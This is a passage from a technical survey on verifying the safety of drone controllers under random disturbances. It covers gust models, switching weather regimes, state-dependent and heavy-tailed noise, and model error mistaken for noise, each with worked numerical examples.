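Here s is the distance the aircraft has flown into the gust, A is the peak gust speed, and H is the distance to the peak. American airworthiness rules for large passenger aircraft require engineers to consider values of H from 30 to 350 feet (9 to 107 metres). A drone at 10 m/s would take between 1.8 and 21 seconds to fly through these gusts.

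MIL-F-8785C specifies only the rising half of this shape. One such rise represents a lasting change in the wind, and two in succession make a complete gust. The specification also includes a 90-degree change in wind direction over a certain change in height, based on the wind during a real accident. According to Moorhouse and Heffley, that wind had no obvious signs of danger but made a busy landing harder. They argue that a purely random gust model is unsuitable for short evaluations with few runs, because evaluators need to stage the critical events.

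A verifier can check a neural controller against every one-minus-cosine gust up to a chosen peak by adding three state variables: the gust's amplitude A, its gradient distance H and the distance flown into it. This gives a worst-case guarantee for gusts of that shape, but not a probability. To derive a probability, the engineer needs to know how often real gusts exceed the chosen peak or have a shape the check does not cover. For example, two moderate gusts timed to match the drone's oscillation may be more dangerous than one strong gust.

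The military models serve a different purpose from certificates. Moorhouse and Heffley write that a standard only needs a model good enough to judge or compare aircraft, not a faithful copy of the real world. Such a model can rank two controllers correctly and still give the wrong probability for a one-in-a-million gust.

### Wind in verification studies

Much of the verification work described so far used triangular or Gaussian noise with no connection to a gust model. In the AIhub article *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022), Thom Badings and Nils Jansen describe an example with turbulence from their own research. A drone must deliver a package to a target area without hitting obstacles, while turbulence disturbs its position and velocity. The model is linear with six state variables, and the disturbance is not Gaussian.

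The method uses a finite number of observed disturbances and does not need a formula for the noise. It divides the states into a finite number of regions and defines actions that move the drone from one region to another. It then uses the observed disturbances to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of each possible outcome. The result is a type of Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when actions have random outcomes. Verification software finds a controller for this model that reaches the target with a probability above a chosen threshold. The controller therefore comes from the finite model instead of from a neural network.

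Using observed disturbances solves the problem of the distribution's shape, but it does not account for how gusts persist over time. The regions divide only the drone's own six variables, so the model cannot record that a gust is still blowing. Adding the Dryden filters for the three gust components would raise the number of variables from six to eleven.

The example also shows that the strength of turbulence can change the best decision. The computed controller takes a short route through a narrow gap between the obstacles when turbulence is weak, and a longer route around them when it is strong. Badings and Jansen point out that the wind may vary from day to day, and a controller computed for a calm day would still fly through the gap on a windy one.

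## Conditions that change between and during missions

The wind may differ between a drone's flights and may also change during a flight, so no single noise distribution describes the disturbances. The right way to repair the guarantee depends on how conditions change. In a slow drift, the distribution changes gradually, as when a motor wears out over a year. In a sudden change, such as a chipped propeller, a new distribution permanently replaces the old one. In switching, conditions move back and forth between a few regimes, such as calm and storm, each with its own distribution.

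Even slow drift can make a fitted noise distribution badly wrong. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, its standard deviation rises steadily from 1 to 1.4 over a year, and a step fails when the noise exceeds 5. A Gaussian fitted to the whole year's data gives a failure probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per step, but the true probability at the end of the year is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times higher. Stationarity tests can detect this drift, but only if the logs cover enough of the year.

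### Pooling calm and storm

Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in 90% of conditions and 3 in the other 10%, and a step again fails when the noise exceeds 5. The pooled variance is

0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.8

so one Gaussian fitted to all the data has a standard deviation of 1.34. It gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per step, or 1% over 100 steps. In a storm the true figure is 0.048 per step, and in calm air it is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The average over both is 0.0048, nearly 50 times what the fitted Gaussian gives, because a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian has a heavier tail than a single Gaussian with the same variance.

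An engineer can correct the tail by using the mixture as the noise distribution. But a certificate that assumes i.i.d. noise then treats the regime as drawn afresh at every step, while real storms persist from one step to the next. The next table gives the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps. Storms make up 10% of the time in every row, and the middle two rows assume that the chance of a switch at each step depends only on the current regime.

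| Average length of a storm | All missions | Missions that start in calm air | Missions that start in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 steps (regime drawn afresh at every step) | 38% | 38% | 41% |
| 20 steps | 25% | 22% | 60% |
| 100 steps | 15% | 7% | 84% |
| Whole mission | 10% | 0.003% | 99% |

Longer storms lower the overall failure rate because the fatal pushes are concentrated in fewer missions, but they also make that rate less informative about any one mission. In the last row, at most 10% of missions fail, which may be what an insurer of a large fleet needs to know. An operator about to launch into a storm needs to know the failure risk for that mission, which is 99%.

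The i.i.d. mixture overstates the overall risk in this example, but it can also understate the risk. Suppose the controller can recover from one push above 5 but fails after two in a row. Drawing the regime independently at every step gives a 0.2% chance of failure over 100 steps. If the regime lasts the whole mission, the chance is 1.9% overall and 19% in a storm.

There are four main repairs, and they need different information.

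| Repair | What the engineer must know | Must the regime be observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate that depends on the regime | Each regime's noise law, and at least limits on the switching probabilities | Only if the policy uses it |
| Time-varying certificate | The noise law at every step, in advance | No |
| One certificate for all regimes | Each regime's noise law | No |
| Certificate for stated conditions | The noise law under those conditions, and the chance of leaving them | Yes, at least before take-off |

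### A certificate that depends on the regime

Suppose the next regime depends only on the present one, which makes the sequence of regimes a Markov chain, and the disturbance depends on the past only through the present regime. The state and the regime together are then Markov, so the engineer can write the certificate as V(x, r), where r is the regime. For a RASM, the expected-decrease condition in calm air becomes

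P(calm stays calm) × E[V(next x, calm)] + P(calm turns to storm) × E[V(next x, storm)] ≤ V(x, calm) − ε

Both expectations use the noise law for calm air. The storm regime has a matching condition with its own noise law and switching probabilities. With more regimes, the left side has one term for each regime that could come next. The other RASM conditions, including the limit on V at the start, must also hold in every regime.

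Take the earlier drone with x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), where the variance of w was 0.28 in rough spells (a quarter of the time) and 0.04 otherwise. Suppose now that rough spells last ten steps on average, so that one ends with probability 0.1 per step and a new one starts with probability 0.033. Let V be x² in smooth air and x² + 1.8 in a rough spell. Its expected change in one step is

rough: −0.19x² + 0.28 − 0.1 × 1.8 = −0.19x² + 0.1

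smooth: −0.19x² + 0.04 + 0.033 × 1.8 = −0.19x² + 0.1

V now falls on average in both regimes whenever the drone is more than 0.73 from the centre line. The added 1.8 accounts in advance for the extra spread that the rest of the spell will cause.

If the unsafe set begins at a distance of 6, V is at least 36 there. For a drone that starts at x = 1.5, Ville's inequality bounds the failure probability at 2.25/36, or 6.3%, if the flight starts in smooth air and 4.05/36, or 11.3%, if it starts in a rough spell. An operator who can't tell which regime the flight will start in has to use 11.3%. Averaging the two bounds with weights of three quarters and one quarter gives 7.5%, but that only bounds the average failure probability across all missions.

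Rough conditions that last 100 steps require adding 18 to V while they last, which raises the bound for a mission that starts in them to 56%. If the new conditions never end, as with a chipped propeller, no added constant helps, and V has to decrease under the new disturbance distribution alone.

Lavaei and Frazzoli (2022), in *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Interconnected Stochastic Systems with Markovian Switching*, use a certificate B(x, r) of this kind for safety over a fixed number of steps. They require its expected next value to be at most κB + ψ, where κ is below 1 and ψ is a small allowance. If the level that B must reach on unsafe states is at least ψ/(1 − κ), then from any starting regime

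P(failure within N steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − B(start)/level) × (1 − ψ/level)^N

Unlike the earlier finite-horizon bound, this one approaches 100% gradually. In the example with ten minutes of flight, it is 46%, compared with 61% for the earlier bound. However, it requires a stricter condition, because B must shrink by a fixed fraction before the allowance is added.

As with wind added to the state, the policy in the rough-air example doesn't need the regime as an input. Lavaei and Frazzoli's controller does, so they assume that a device detects the regime in real time. They also assume that the switching probabilities are known. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Adaptive Stabilizability of Continuous-Time Markov Jump Linear Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that engineers generally cannot implement such a controller directly when the regime is hidden.

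Lavaei and Frazzoli search for polynomial certificates and controllers. For a neural policy, a grid-based verifier could check the condition once for each regime. Two regimes would double the number of grid points, a much smaller increase than adding wind as a continuous variable would cause.

### When the switching probabilities are uncertain

Switching probabilities are hard to estimate because each storm counts as only one event. If a log contains three storm onsets, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of onsets runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, a factor of 14.

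The verifier can use limits on the switching probabilities instead of exact values. Suppose the engineer knows only that a rough spell ends with probability at least 0.08 per step and starts with probability at most 0.04. If 2 is added to V during rough spells, the expected change in V is at most −0.19x² + 0.12 in both regimes. V is therefore expected to fall whenever the drone is more than 0.79 from the centre line, compared with 0.73 before. If the limits hold regardless of what has happened so far, the regimes don't have to form a Markov chain. This matters because a real storm may become more likely to end the longer it has lasted.

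*Formal Controller Synthesis for Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Rickard, Badings and colleagues, 2022) uses such limits to design controllers for systems with linear dynamics in each regime. Each regime has its own unknown noise distribution, from which the engineer has independent samples. Like the method in the package-delivery example, this one works with regions of states and bounds on the probabilities of moving between them. It can also handle switching probabilities known only to within an interval. If they are completely unknown, the controller has to work under any change of regime. In both cases the controller receives the current regime as an input. The noise within a regime must still be i.i.d., so lasting gusts have to be handled separately.

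An assumed minimum stay in each regime can replace the switching probabilities. Suppose each regime has its own certificate, whose expected value falls by at least 1% per step, and a switch at most doubles the value. A stay of 69 steps is then enough to offset the doubling. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020) uses conditions on the length of stay, but for systems in which the controller decides when to switch. For weather, the engineer would need evidence that storms and calm spells last that long.

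### A certificate that follows a schedule

When conditions change predictably, the certificate can depend on time. For example, a drone that descends from 100 to 10 metres meets different turbulence at each height, and the flight plan gives the height at every step.

For safety alone, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use a function B(x, i) of the state and the number of steps left, i. It must be at least 1 on unsafe states, and at every safe state it must satisfy

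E[B(next x, i − 1)] ≤ B(x, i) + β_i

The failure probability is then at most the starting value of B plus the sum of all the allowances β_i. The paper assumes i.i.d. noise and obstacles that move along known paths. But as with the reach-avoid certificates, an engineer who knows the noise schedule can use a different noise law at each step. In a flight of N steps, the condition with i steps left must use the law for step N − i.

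The same paper describes a certificate that doesn't depend on time, because the state includes the obstacles' positions. An engineer could add a drifting wind strength to the state too, which would allow the drift to be partly random, but the extra dimensions are again the drawback.

A function for every step is expensive too. In their work on reach-avoid certificates, Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps. For an aircraft model with three state variables, certifying 10 steps took 59 seconds and certifying 30 steps took 1,124 seconds. At the cubic rate, 600 steps would take about 95 days. The extra work did give a better bound: 99% for 30 steps, using polynomials of degree six, compared with 70% for a single polynomial of degree 24. (The noise law in these tests was the same at every step, so they don't show how well the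 method handles changing weather.)

An engineer can reduce the work by dividing the flight into a few phases, each with one noise law and one function. At each handover, the new function must be no larger than the old one at any state the drone could be in. If a weather front could arrive at any time within a ten-minute window, the condition has to hold under both the old and the new law throughout that window.

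### One certificate for all regimes

A single function V can also serve for every regime if its expected value decreases under each regime's disturbance distribution. The proof then holds for any pattern of switching, even one that depends on past disturbances. In the rough-air example, the expected value of V = x² decreases in both regimes whenever the drone is more than 1.21 from the centre line. From x = 1.5, this V bounds the probability of failure at 6.3% in either regime, but it proves only that the drone gets within 1.21 of the centre line, whereas the regime-dependent certificate proved that it gets within 0.73.

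The verifier should check the disturbance distribution of every regime, even if the storm seems the worst. Checking only the storm is enough for V = x² with zero-mean noise, because a larger variance always raises the expected value of x². It can miss a failure when a neural certificate has a local peak, because strong wind moves the drone off the peak to lower values, while calm air leaves it there.

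Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2021) prove bounds of this kind in continuous time in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*. Their numerical example is a system with two state variables that switches between two sets of dynamics. They certify a probability of at least 99.788% that the system, starting from a given region, does not visit both of two other regions within 10 units of time. The paper gives no switching rates for the example, so the result appears to use one common certificate and to hold for any switching pattern.

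The figure depends mostly on the first visit, because the system has to reach one of the two regions before it can visit both. The bound on each possible first visit was about 0.2%. For one order of visits, the bound on going from the first region to the second was an uninformative 100%. Each certificate was a polynomial with 21 coefficients and took an average of three hours to find. The computation also requires a bounded set of states. The paper suggests treating the system as stopped when it reaches the edge of that set, but the guarantee then covers the system only up to that point. The theorem allows a different noise strength in each regime, but the example used the same noise in both, so it tests changes in the dynamics but not in disturbances such as weather.

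A common certificate may not exist. *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the conditions for one are restrictive and that the search for one may fail even when the system is safe. It studies an intermediate approach that uses several barrier functions linked by a graph and still allows arbitrary switching.

The certificates of Chen and colleagues also cover regimes that the engineer hasn't listed, because the noise law may change at every step as long as it stays within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the nominal law. Covering storms this way can be very conservative. In the pooled-data example, the storm law is at a distance of 1.6 from the calm law, and 4.8% of steps fail in a storm. But a certificate that allows a distance of 1.6 must also cover a law under which 40% of steps fail.

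### Certificates for stated operating conditions

If no controller is safe enough in a storm, the engineer can certify the calm regime alone and make the weather part of the claim. For the pooled-data example, such a claim might read: "The failure probability is at most 0.003% over 100 steps, provided the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 throughout the flight." The operator then needs a way to check the condition before take-off and a reason to expect it to last until landing. For all flights that the operator allows,

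P(failure) ≤ certified failure probability + P(conditions leave the stated range)

The second term can easily be larger. Suppose the regime lasts the whole mission, and the operator cancels every flight when the forecast predicts a storm. If the forecast misses one storm in 20 and never gives a false alarm, 0.55% of the remaining flights meet a storm, and nearly all of these fail. The overall failure rate is then almost 200 times the certified figure, so improving the forecast would help far more than improving the controller.

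A check at take-off is also less useful when storms are short, because a new one can start during the flight. Taking off only in calm conditions lowers the failure rate from 15% to 7% when storms last 100 steps on average, but only from 25% to 22% when they last 20. A monitor such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) can raise an alarm during the flight, but the drone still needs time to land. If landing takes 30 seconds, the certificate has to cover another 300 steps in the worse conditions.

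## Noise that depends on the state or the control input

A drone can also change its own disturbances by where it flies and how hard it works its motors. Many of the methods so far assume additive noise,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

where w(t) has the same distribution at every state. A more realistic model is often

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)) × w(t)

Here w(t) can still be i.i.d., but the function g makes it stronger at some states and control inputs than at others.

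Motors are one source of such noise. A motor whose thrust is accurate to within 2% can be off by 0.1 newtons at a thrust of 5 newtons and by 0.2 at 10. Another source is a stereo camera, which estimates distance from the difference between two images. Its error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of 1 cm at 2 metres becomes about 25 cm at 10 metres. Gusts also push harder on a fast drone, because drag grows with the square of airspeed. A 1 m/s headwind gust adds about four times as much drag at 10 m/s as at 2 m/s. Close to the ground, air from the propellers bounces back and shakes the drone.

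### Which methods allow it

The general theory of RASMs covers this kind of noise if the engineer knows g, since f(x, u) + g(x, u) × w is a special case of the dynamics that Žikelić and colleagues allow. The expected-decrease condition applies to one state at a time, so the verifier can use a different noise strength at each state.

The grid check becomes harder, though, because it needs a limit on how fast the next state can change with the present one. A term such as 0.5wx has a slope of 0.5w, which is unbounded if w is Gaussian. Cutting off w at four standard deviations limits the slope of 0.9x + 0.5wx to 2.9, but the slope without noise is only 0.9, so the grid has to be finer.

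Other methods assume additive noise. In their work on neural barrier functions, Mathiesen and colleagues add an independent disturbance to a function of the current state. *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works in continuous time and multiplies Brownian motion by a constant matrix. Its safety condition would allow a matrix that varies with the state, but checking the condition from a finite number of points would then also require a bound on how fast the matrix changes.

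The data-driven method of Mathiesen and colleagues also relies on additive noise, because it uses a disturbance recorded at one state to check the certificate at every other state. If g varies, disturbances recorded near the centre of the lane understate the noise wherever g is larger.

### A stable system with infinite variance

State-dependent noise can make a certificate fail even when both noise sources are Gaussian and the system is stable. Consider

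x(t+1) = (0.9 + 0.5w(t)) × x(t) + v(t)

where w(t) and v(t) are independent Gaussian variables with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E[x(t+1)²] = (0.9² + 0.5²) × x(t)² + 1 = 1.06x(t)² + 1

The expected value of x² therefore rises at every state. For any quadratic V(x) = ax² + bx + c with a > 0, the expected changes at x and −x add up to 0.12ax² + 2a, which is positive. V cannot fall in expectation at both states, so this system has no quadratic certificate.

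An engineer could easily miss the problem in a log from a calm flight. While x stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation of the residual stays between 1 and 1.03, so the engineer would probably fit the additive model x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + v(t). Under that model, x² falls on average whenever x is more than 2.3 from zero, and a quadratic certificate passes. But the true standard deviation of the residual at x = 5 is 2.7.

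The state still settles into a stationary distribution. The absolute value of the multiplier 0.9 + 0.5w exceeds 1 in 42% of steps, but its logarithm averages −0.31, so over many steps a deviation typically shrinks by about 26% per step. After 100 steps, a deviation has typically shrunk by a factor of more than ten trillion, but the mean square deviation has grown 340-fold. This growth comes almost entirely from rare runs in which many large multipliers follow one another.

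*The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) gives the general theorem, due to Kesten, Vervaat and Goldie, under which the state approaches the same stationary distribution from any start, and that distribution has power-law tails. According to the paper, the theorem also holds when the multipliers follow a suitable Markov chain with finitely many states, so they don't have to be independent over time.

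### How Gaussian noise produces a power law

Kesten's result also gives the exponent of the tail. As Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025) explain in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, the exponent α for one state variable is the positive number that solves

E[|multiplier|^α] = 1

In the example, α is about 1.7, so the probability that |x| exceeds a large value y falls off as y^(−1.7). Therefore, |x| has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

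Troude and Sornette (2025), in *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes*, attribute the power law to bursts in which the multiplier stays above 1. The state grows exponentially with the length of a burst, and the probability of a burst falls exponentially with its length. Suppose each further step of a burst doubles the state and happens with probability 1/4. A burst of n steps then multiplies the state by 2^n with probability (1/4)^n, which is the inverse square of the growth and therefore a power law with an exponent of 2.

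Testing w or v for heavy tails would not reveal this, because both are Gaussian. The next state is also Gaussian given the present one, but the heavy tail builds up over many steps.

Bounding w doesn't necessarily remove the heavy tail either. If w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the multiplier lies between 0.4 and 1.4, and the equation gives α ≈ 3.4. The variance is now finite, but the tail is still a power law. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) cites a result by Goldie and Grübel that the tail is at least exponentially light if the multiplier never exceeds 1. In the example, that condition would require w to stay between about −0.2 and 0.2.

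With several state variables, the engineer can't rule out heavy tails by checking that the eigenvalues of the random matrix are always below 1 in size. Troude and Sornette show that a matrix with nearly parallel eigenvectors can temporarily amplify a deviation even when all its eigenvalues are stable, and that a sequence of such matrices can produce a power-law tail. Their formulas for the exponent rely on simplifying assumptions, including independence between the eigenvalues and the geometry of the eigenvectors.

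### What a smaller power can prove

Since E|x|^s is finite for every s below 1.7, a certificate of the form V(x) = |x|^s may still work. For s = 1, the average size of the multiplier is 0.914, and |x| falls on average whenever it is above about 1.7. For s = 1.5, the multiplier scales |x|^1.5 by 0.964 on average, but because of the additive noise v, |x|^1.5 falls on average only when |x| is above about 3.8.

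Suppose the system starts within 5 of zero and the unsafe set begins at a distance of 500. V then has to grow by a factor of 100^s before a failure, so Ville's inequality gives these results:

| Certificate | Smallest target set | Certified reach-avoid probability |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | About 1.7 either side of zero | 99% |
| \|x\|^1.5 | About 3.8 either side of zero | 99.9% |
| x² | None | None (99.99% if the expected value fell) |

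A larger power gives a higher probability but requires a wider target. At s = 1.7, the target would have to extend about 16 on either side of zero, which is already wider than the initial set.

To certify 99.9999%, the unsafe set must begin 10,000 times as far from zero as the edge of the initial set when s = 1.5, and a million times as far when s = 1. A better certificate couldn't improve much on this. Rhee and colleagues prove that the mean time to leave the interval from −R to R grows roughly as R^α, so making the interval ten times wider makes exits only about 50 times rarer. With the additive model, moving the limit from four to five standard deviations of x makes exits rarer by a larger factor.

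Their proof involves the same trade-off. They use supermartingales to derive a lower bound of order R^s on the mean exit time, for each s below α.

A quadratic function is still useful for short flights if the engineer allows for its growth, as with a finite-horizon barrier function:

P(|x| reaches R within N steps) ≤ [1.06^N × x(0)² + (1.06^N − 1)/0.06] / R²

For x(0) = 5 and R = 500, this bounds the failure probability at 0.02% over 10 steps and 5.6% over 100. The bound is lower than the 0.1% from |x|^1.5 for up to about 30 steps, but it gives no guarantee for a one-minute flight of 600 steps.

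### Sensor noise and the slope of the policy

A neural policy can turn ordinary sensor noise into state-dependent noise. If the sensor reads x + n instead of x, the control input is

policy(x + n) ≈ policy(x) + slope of the policy at x × n

The error n may have the same distribution everywhere, but its effect on the input depends on the local slope.

Suppose a policy sets the drone's tilt to −tanh(5x) times the maximum tilt, where x is the offset in metres. The slope has magnitude 5 at the centre line but only 0.13 half a metre away, where the tilt is close to its maximum. A 2 cm sensor error therefore changes the tilt by 10% of the maximum at the centre line and by 0.3% half a metre away, so the noise is strongest in the middle of the lane. A policy that steers left or right around an obstacle has its steepest slope where the direction switches, and a small sensor error there can reverse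 the command.

Žikelić and colleagues use ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The slope is constant within each piece, so the approximation above is exact as long as x and x + n lie in the same piece. Across boundaries, the change in the control input is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the size of n. Their training procedure penalises large values of this constant to allow a coarser grid, and the penalty should also limit how much sensor noise reaches the motors.

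In their model, however, the network receives the exact state. To certify a loop with sensor noise n, the engineer has to include n in the disturbance and write the dynamics as f(x, policy(x + n), w). The theorem then still applies for a fixed policy. Bounding only the resulting noise in the control input would be simpler, but the bound would use the network's steepest slope at every state.

When the sensor error is proportional to x, the policy's gain determines the random multiplier. The multiplier 0.9 + 0.5w could arise in a system that multiplies its deviation by 3.4 per step without control. Let the controller subtract k times the measured deviation, and let the measurement have a random error with a standard deviation of 20%. The multiplier is then

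3.4 − k × (1 + 0.2w)

For k = 2.5, this has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the example. Increasing k brings the mean closer to zero but amplifies the sensor error. The mean square is smallest at k ≈ 3.3, where it is 0.44 instead of 1.06, so a quadratic certificate works again. If the sensor error were above about 31%, no k would bring the mean square below 1, and the engineer would need either a better sensor or a certificate with a smaller power, which gives a weaker guarantee.

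### Bounds for linear systems with random dynamics

Moussa and colleagues study systems with several state variables and both kinds of noise:

x(t+1) = A(ξ(t)) × x(t) + w(t)

The random vector ξ(t) changes the matrix A at every step. The assumptions are that ξ(t) stays within a known bounded set, that its effect on any fixed state is sub-Gaussian, and that w(t) is sub-Gaussian with mean zero. At each step, x(t), ξ(t) and w(t) must be mutually independent. The distribution of ξ(t) may change over time and need not be Gaussian.

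They derive two bounds on how far the state can be from its mean. Both track a quantity s²(t) that plays the part of the variance in a tail bound. For one state variable with a mean of zero, and with σ² as the corresponding quantity for w, the updates are

sub-Gaussian bound: s²(t+1) = (largest possible A²) × s²(t) + σ²

sub-exponential bound: s²(t+1) = ρ × E[A²] × s²(t) + σ²

where ρ is a correction factor of at least 1. The sub-Gaussian bound assumes the worst multiplier at every step. The sub-exponential bound uses the average, which is usually much smaller, but its margin grows faster at low failure probabilities. Lowering the allowed failure probability from 1% to one in a million multiplies the sub-Gaussian margin by 1.7 and can multiply the sub-exponential one by up to 3.

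The researchers compared the bounds on a system with three state variables and a matrix whose random parts came from Gaussian distributions truncated at two standard deviations. For a failure probability of 0.1%, the sub-exponential margin levelled off over 60 steps. One version of the sub-Gaussian bound, which used the smallest possible matrix at each step, grew substantially over the same period. A simpler version, which used a single number instead of a matrix, grew much more slowly and eventually converged, so minimising the bound at each step was a poor strategy over many steps.

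At step 9, the simpler sub-Gaussian bound was tighter than the sub-exponential bound for failure probabilities below about 0.45% and looser above that. The sub-Gaussian bound would therefore be the better choice in this system for the probabilities in most safety certificates. A third bound, which used only the covariance, was particularly loose at small failure probabilities.

The test system was favourable in that none of its possible matrices could lengthen a deviation, since the largest squared gain was about 0.99. In the earlier example, if w is uniform between −1 and 1, the multiplier can reach 1.4, and the sub-Gaussian margin grows by up to 40% per step, or about 600 million-fold over 60 steps. The sub-exponential bound can't settle at a fixed margin for every failure probability either, because the stationary distribution has a power-law tail, which no sub-exponential bound covers.

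Both bounds apply to a single time and require a linear closed loop, which excludes most neural policies. Moussa and colleagues point out that an earlier sub-Gaussian method, for nonlinear systems with non-additive noise, does not cover this kind of random matrix.

### Three ways to handle it

If the noise varies with the state, an engineer can model the noise strength g as a function of the state, use its largest value over a region, or divide the states into regions with separate noise laws. Suppose the drone follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + g(x(t)) × w(t), where w has variance 1. The value of g is 0.1 metres in the middle of the lane and 0.3 metres beyond 1.5 metres from the centre line, where a wall disturbs the air.

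With the correct g, x² falls on average whenever the drone is more than 0.23 metres from the centre line. Using 0.3 metres everywhere instead raises this distance to 0.69 metres, so the certificate can only prove that the drone reaches a band three times as wide. Using two regions with separate noise laws brings the distance back to 0.23 metres.

| Choice | Data needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
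| Model g | Residuals from the whole range of states and inputs | An error in g can invalidate the certificate |
| Largest value over a region | A justified upper limit on g, and the law of w | Wider target or lower certified probability |
| Separate regions | Enough residuals in every region | The number of regions grows quickly |

To model g, the engineer first subtracts the average residual at each state, because an error that is a fixed function of the state is model error, not noise. The size of the remaining residuals gives an estimate of g. Dividing each remaining residual by g gives samples of w, which should have the same distribution everywhere if the model is right.

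A small error in g can change whether a quadratic certificate appears to exist. In the example with the multiplier 0.9 + 0.5w, an engineer who estimated 0.43 instead of 0.5 would get a mean square of 0.995 and wrongly conclude that one exists. For Gaussian noise, estimating a standard deviation to within about 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 independent readings. Even with that many readings, an estimate at the edge of its range would not reliably distinguish 0.43 from 0.5. The verifier should therefore check a range of values for g instead of a single estimate.

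Using the largest noise level for all states and control inputs requires the least flight data. A bench test at full thrust may be enough to bound the motor noise, and a sensor's error at maximum range bounds its error at shorter distances if the error always grows with range. As with calm and stormy weather, the verifier should also check every noise level below the bound unless V is convex.

If each region of the state space has its own noise law, the engineer doesn't need a formula for g. The state determines which law applies, so the engineer also doesn't need the switching probabilities that changing weather requires. But the grid check relies on smoothness, and the law changes abruptly at the boundary between regions. A verifier can handle this by checking the cells along each boundary under both laws.

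The amount of flight data needed depends on the region the drone visits least. In the earlier log of 60 ten-minute flights, the drone came near the lane's edge 20 times. If each visit gives one independent reading, collecting 200 readings there takes 100 hours of flight. Dividing four variables into five parts each gives 625 regions, which require 125,000 independent readings at 200 per region. At one reading every four seconds, this takes almost six days of flight, even if the drone spends the same amount of time in every region.

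## Model errors treated as random noise

A common procedure is to fit a model to flight data, estimate a noise distribution (often a zero-mean Gaussian) from the spread of the residuals, and certify the controller against that noise. This treats the model's errors as part of the noise, which works if they behave like independent random draws. But an unmodelled effect is often a fixed function of the state and the control input. For example, if the model omits the air that a wall deflects back at a drone, the error has the same direction every time the drone passes the wall, so it doesn't average out.

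### Random and repeated errors

Suppose a position accumulates an error of size r at each of 100 steps, and the system fails if the total error reaches 50r in either direction. If each error has a random sign, most of the errors cancel. The total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10r, and the running total reaches the limit in about one run in 1.3 million. If the sign is constant, the total reaches 50r at step 50 of every run.

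A constant error is at least easy to find, because the residuals then average r instead of zero. An error that changes sign across the lane is harder to notice. Let the drone follow

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + e(x(t))

where e is r on the right of the centre line and −r on the left. If the drone spends equal time on both sides, the residuals average zero and have a standard deviation of r, exactly as they would with random signs. A verifier that treats them as noise finds that V(x) = x² falls on average whenever the drone is more than 2.3r from the centre line. In reality, the error always pushes the drone outwards, and V rises until the drone is 10r away. Everywhere between 2.3r and 10r, the verifier accepts states at which V rises every time.

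A small error that repeats at every step can matter even when most of the residual is random. In the 100-step example, suppose the residuals are Gaussian with a root mean square of r. If they are purely random, the probability that their total ends beyond the limit is 6 in 10 million. If a constant error accounts for 1% of the same mean square, the probability rises to 3 in 100,000, and at 10% it rises to 2.6%.

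### Neural network dynamics models

When engineers have no equations for a system, they can train a neural network to predict its next state. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, certify such models in the form

x(t+1) = network(x(t)) + v(t)

where the network represents the system and its controller together. The noise v(t) is Gaussian with a mean of zero and the same covariance at every step. The user supplies this covariance. The paper doesn't give the values used in its experiments or explain how to estimate them.

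The example of a wheeled robot called Husky shows most clearly what the proof covers. The researchers first trained a network to imitate a physics simulator, then trained a policy network, and finally trained a third network to imitate the first two combined. The certificate applies to this third network plus Gaussian noise. That system differs from a real robot because of errors in the third network, errors in the first, and the difference between the simulator and reality.

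If the user estimates the covariance from residuals, the proof treats the repeatable part of the model's errors as random. If the covariance describes only physical disturbances such as wind, the proof leaves those errors out.

The pendulum experiments show how much a certified number can depend on the model rather than the system. Each network in the next table models a pendulum under a given controller, and the verifier divided the safe set into 480 regions for each one.

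| Hidden layers of 64 neurons | Certified safety probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 91.9% |
| 3 | 78.8% |
| 5 | 12.4% |

Modeling the pendulum with a deeper network does not make the pendulum itself more dangerous. The deeper networks may behave slightly differently, but the method also has to enclose each network between linear functions, and using finer regions raised the five-layer figure to 49.2%.

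The paper does not state a time horizon for these results, but the numbers fit only a single step. In one case, the barrier function's expected value can rise by 0.531 per step and the certified probability is 46.8%, so the guarantee would fall to zero over two steps. For the network certified at 99.5%, the allowed rise is 0.005 per step, so the same function would guarantee only about 50% over 100 steps. The researchers also designed corrections to the control input that reduced the allowed rise to about one in a million per step for most models. These corrections make longer guarantees possible, but the guarantees still apply only to the network and its assumed noise.

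The validation loss gives a rough idea of the missing model error. For a double pendulum, the reported loss is 0.001. If this is the mean squared error of each variable, a typical error is about 0.03 per step. The first four variables start within 0.1 of the origin, and the safe limit for two of them is 0.6. An uncorrected error of 0.03 in a constant direction would move either of those two from 0.1 to 0.6 in about 16 steps.

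Learning the noise law from data doesn't remove the problem. Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, make no assumption about the shape of the noise law, but they need independent samples from it and a known f. They suggest recovering the samples from observed states and control inputs. Their margin for sampling error in a transition probability is

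√(ln(2/β) / (2N))

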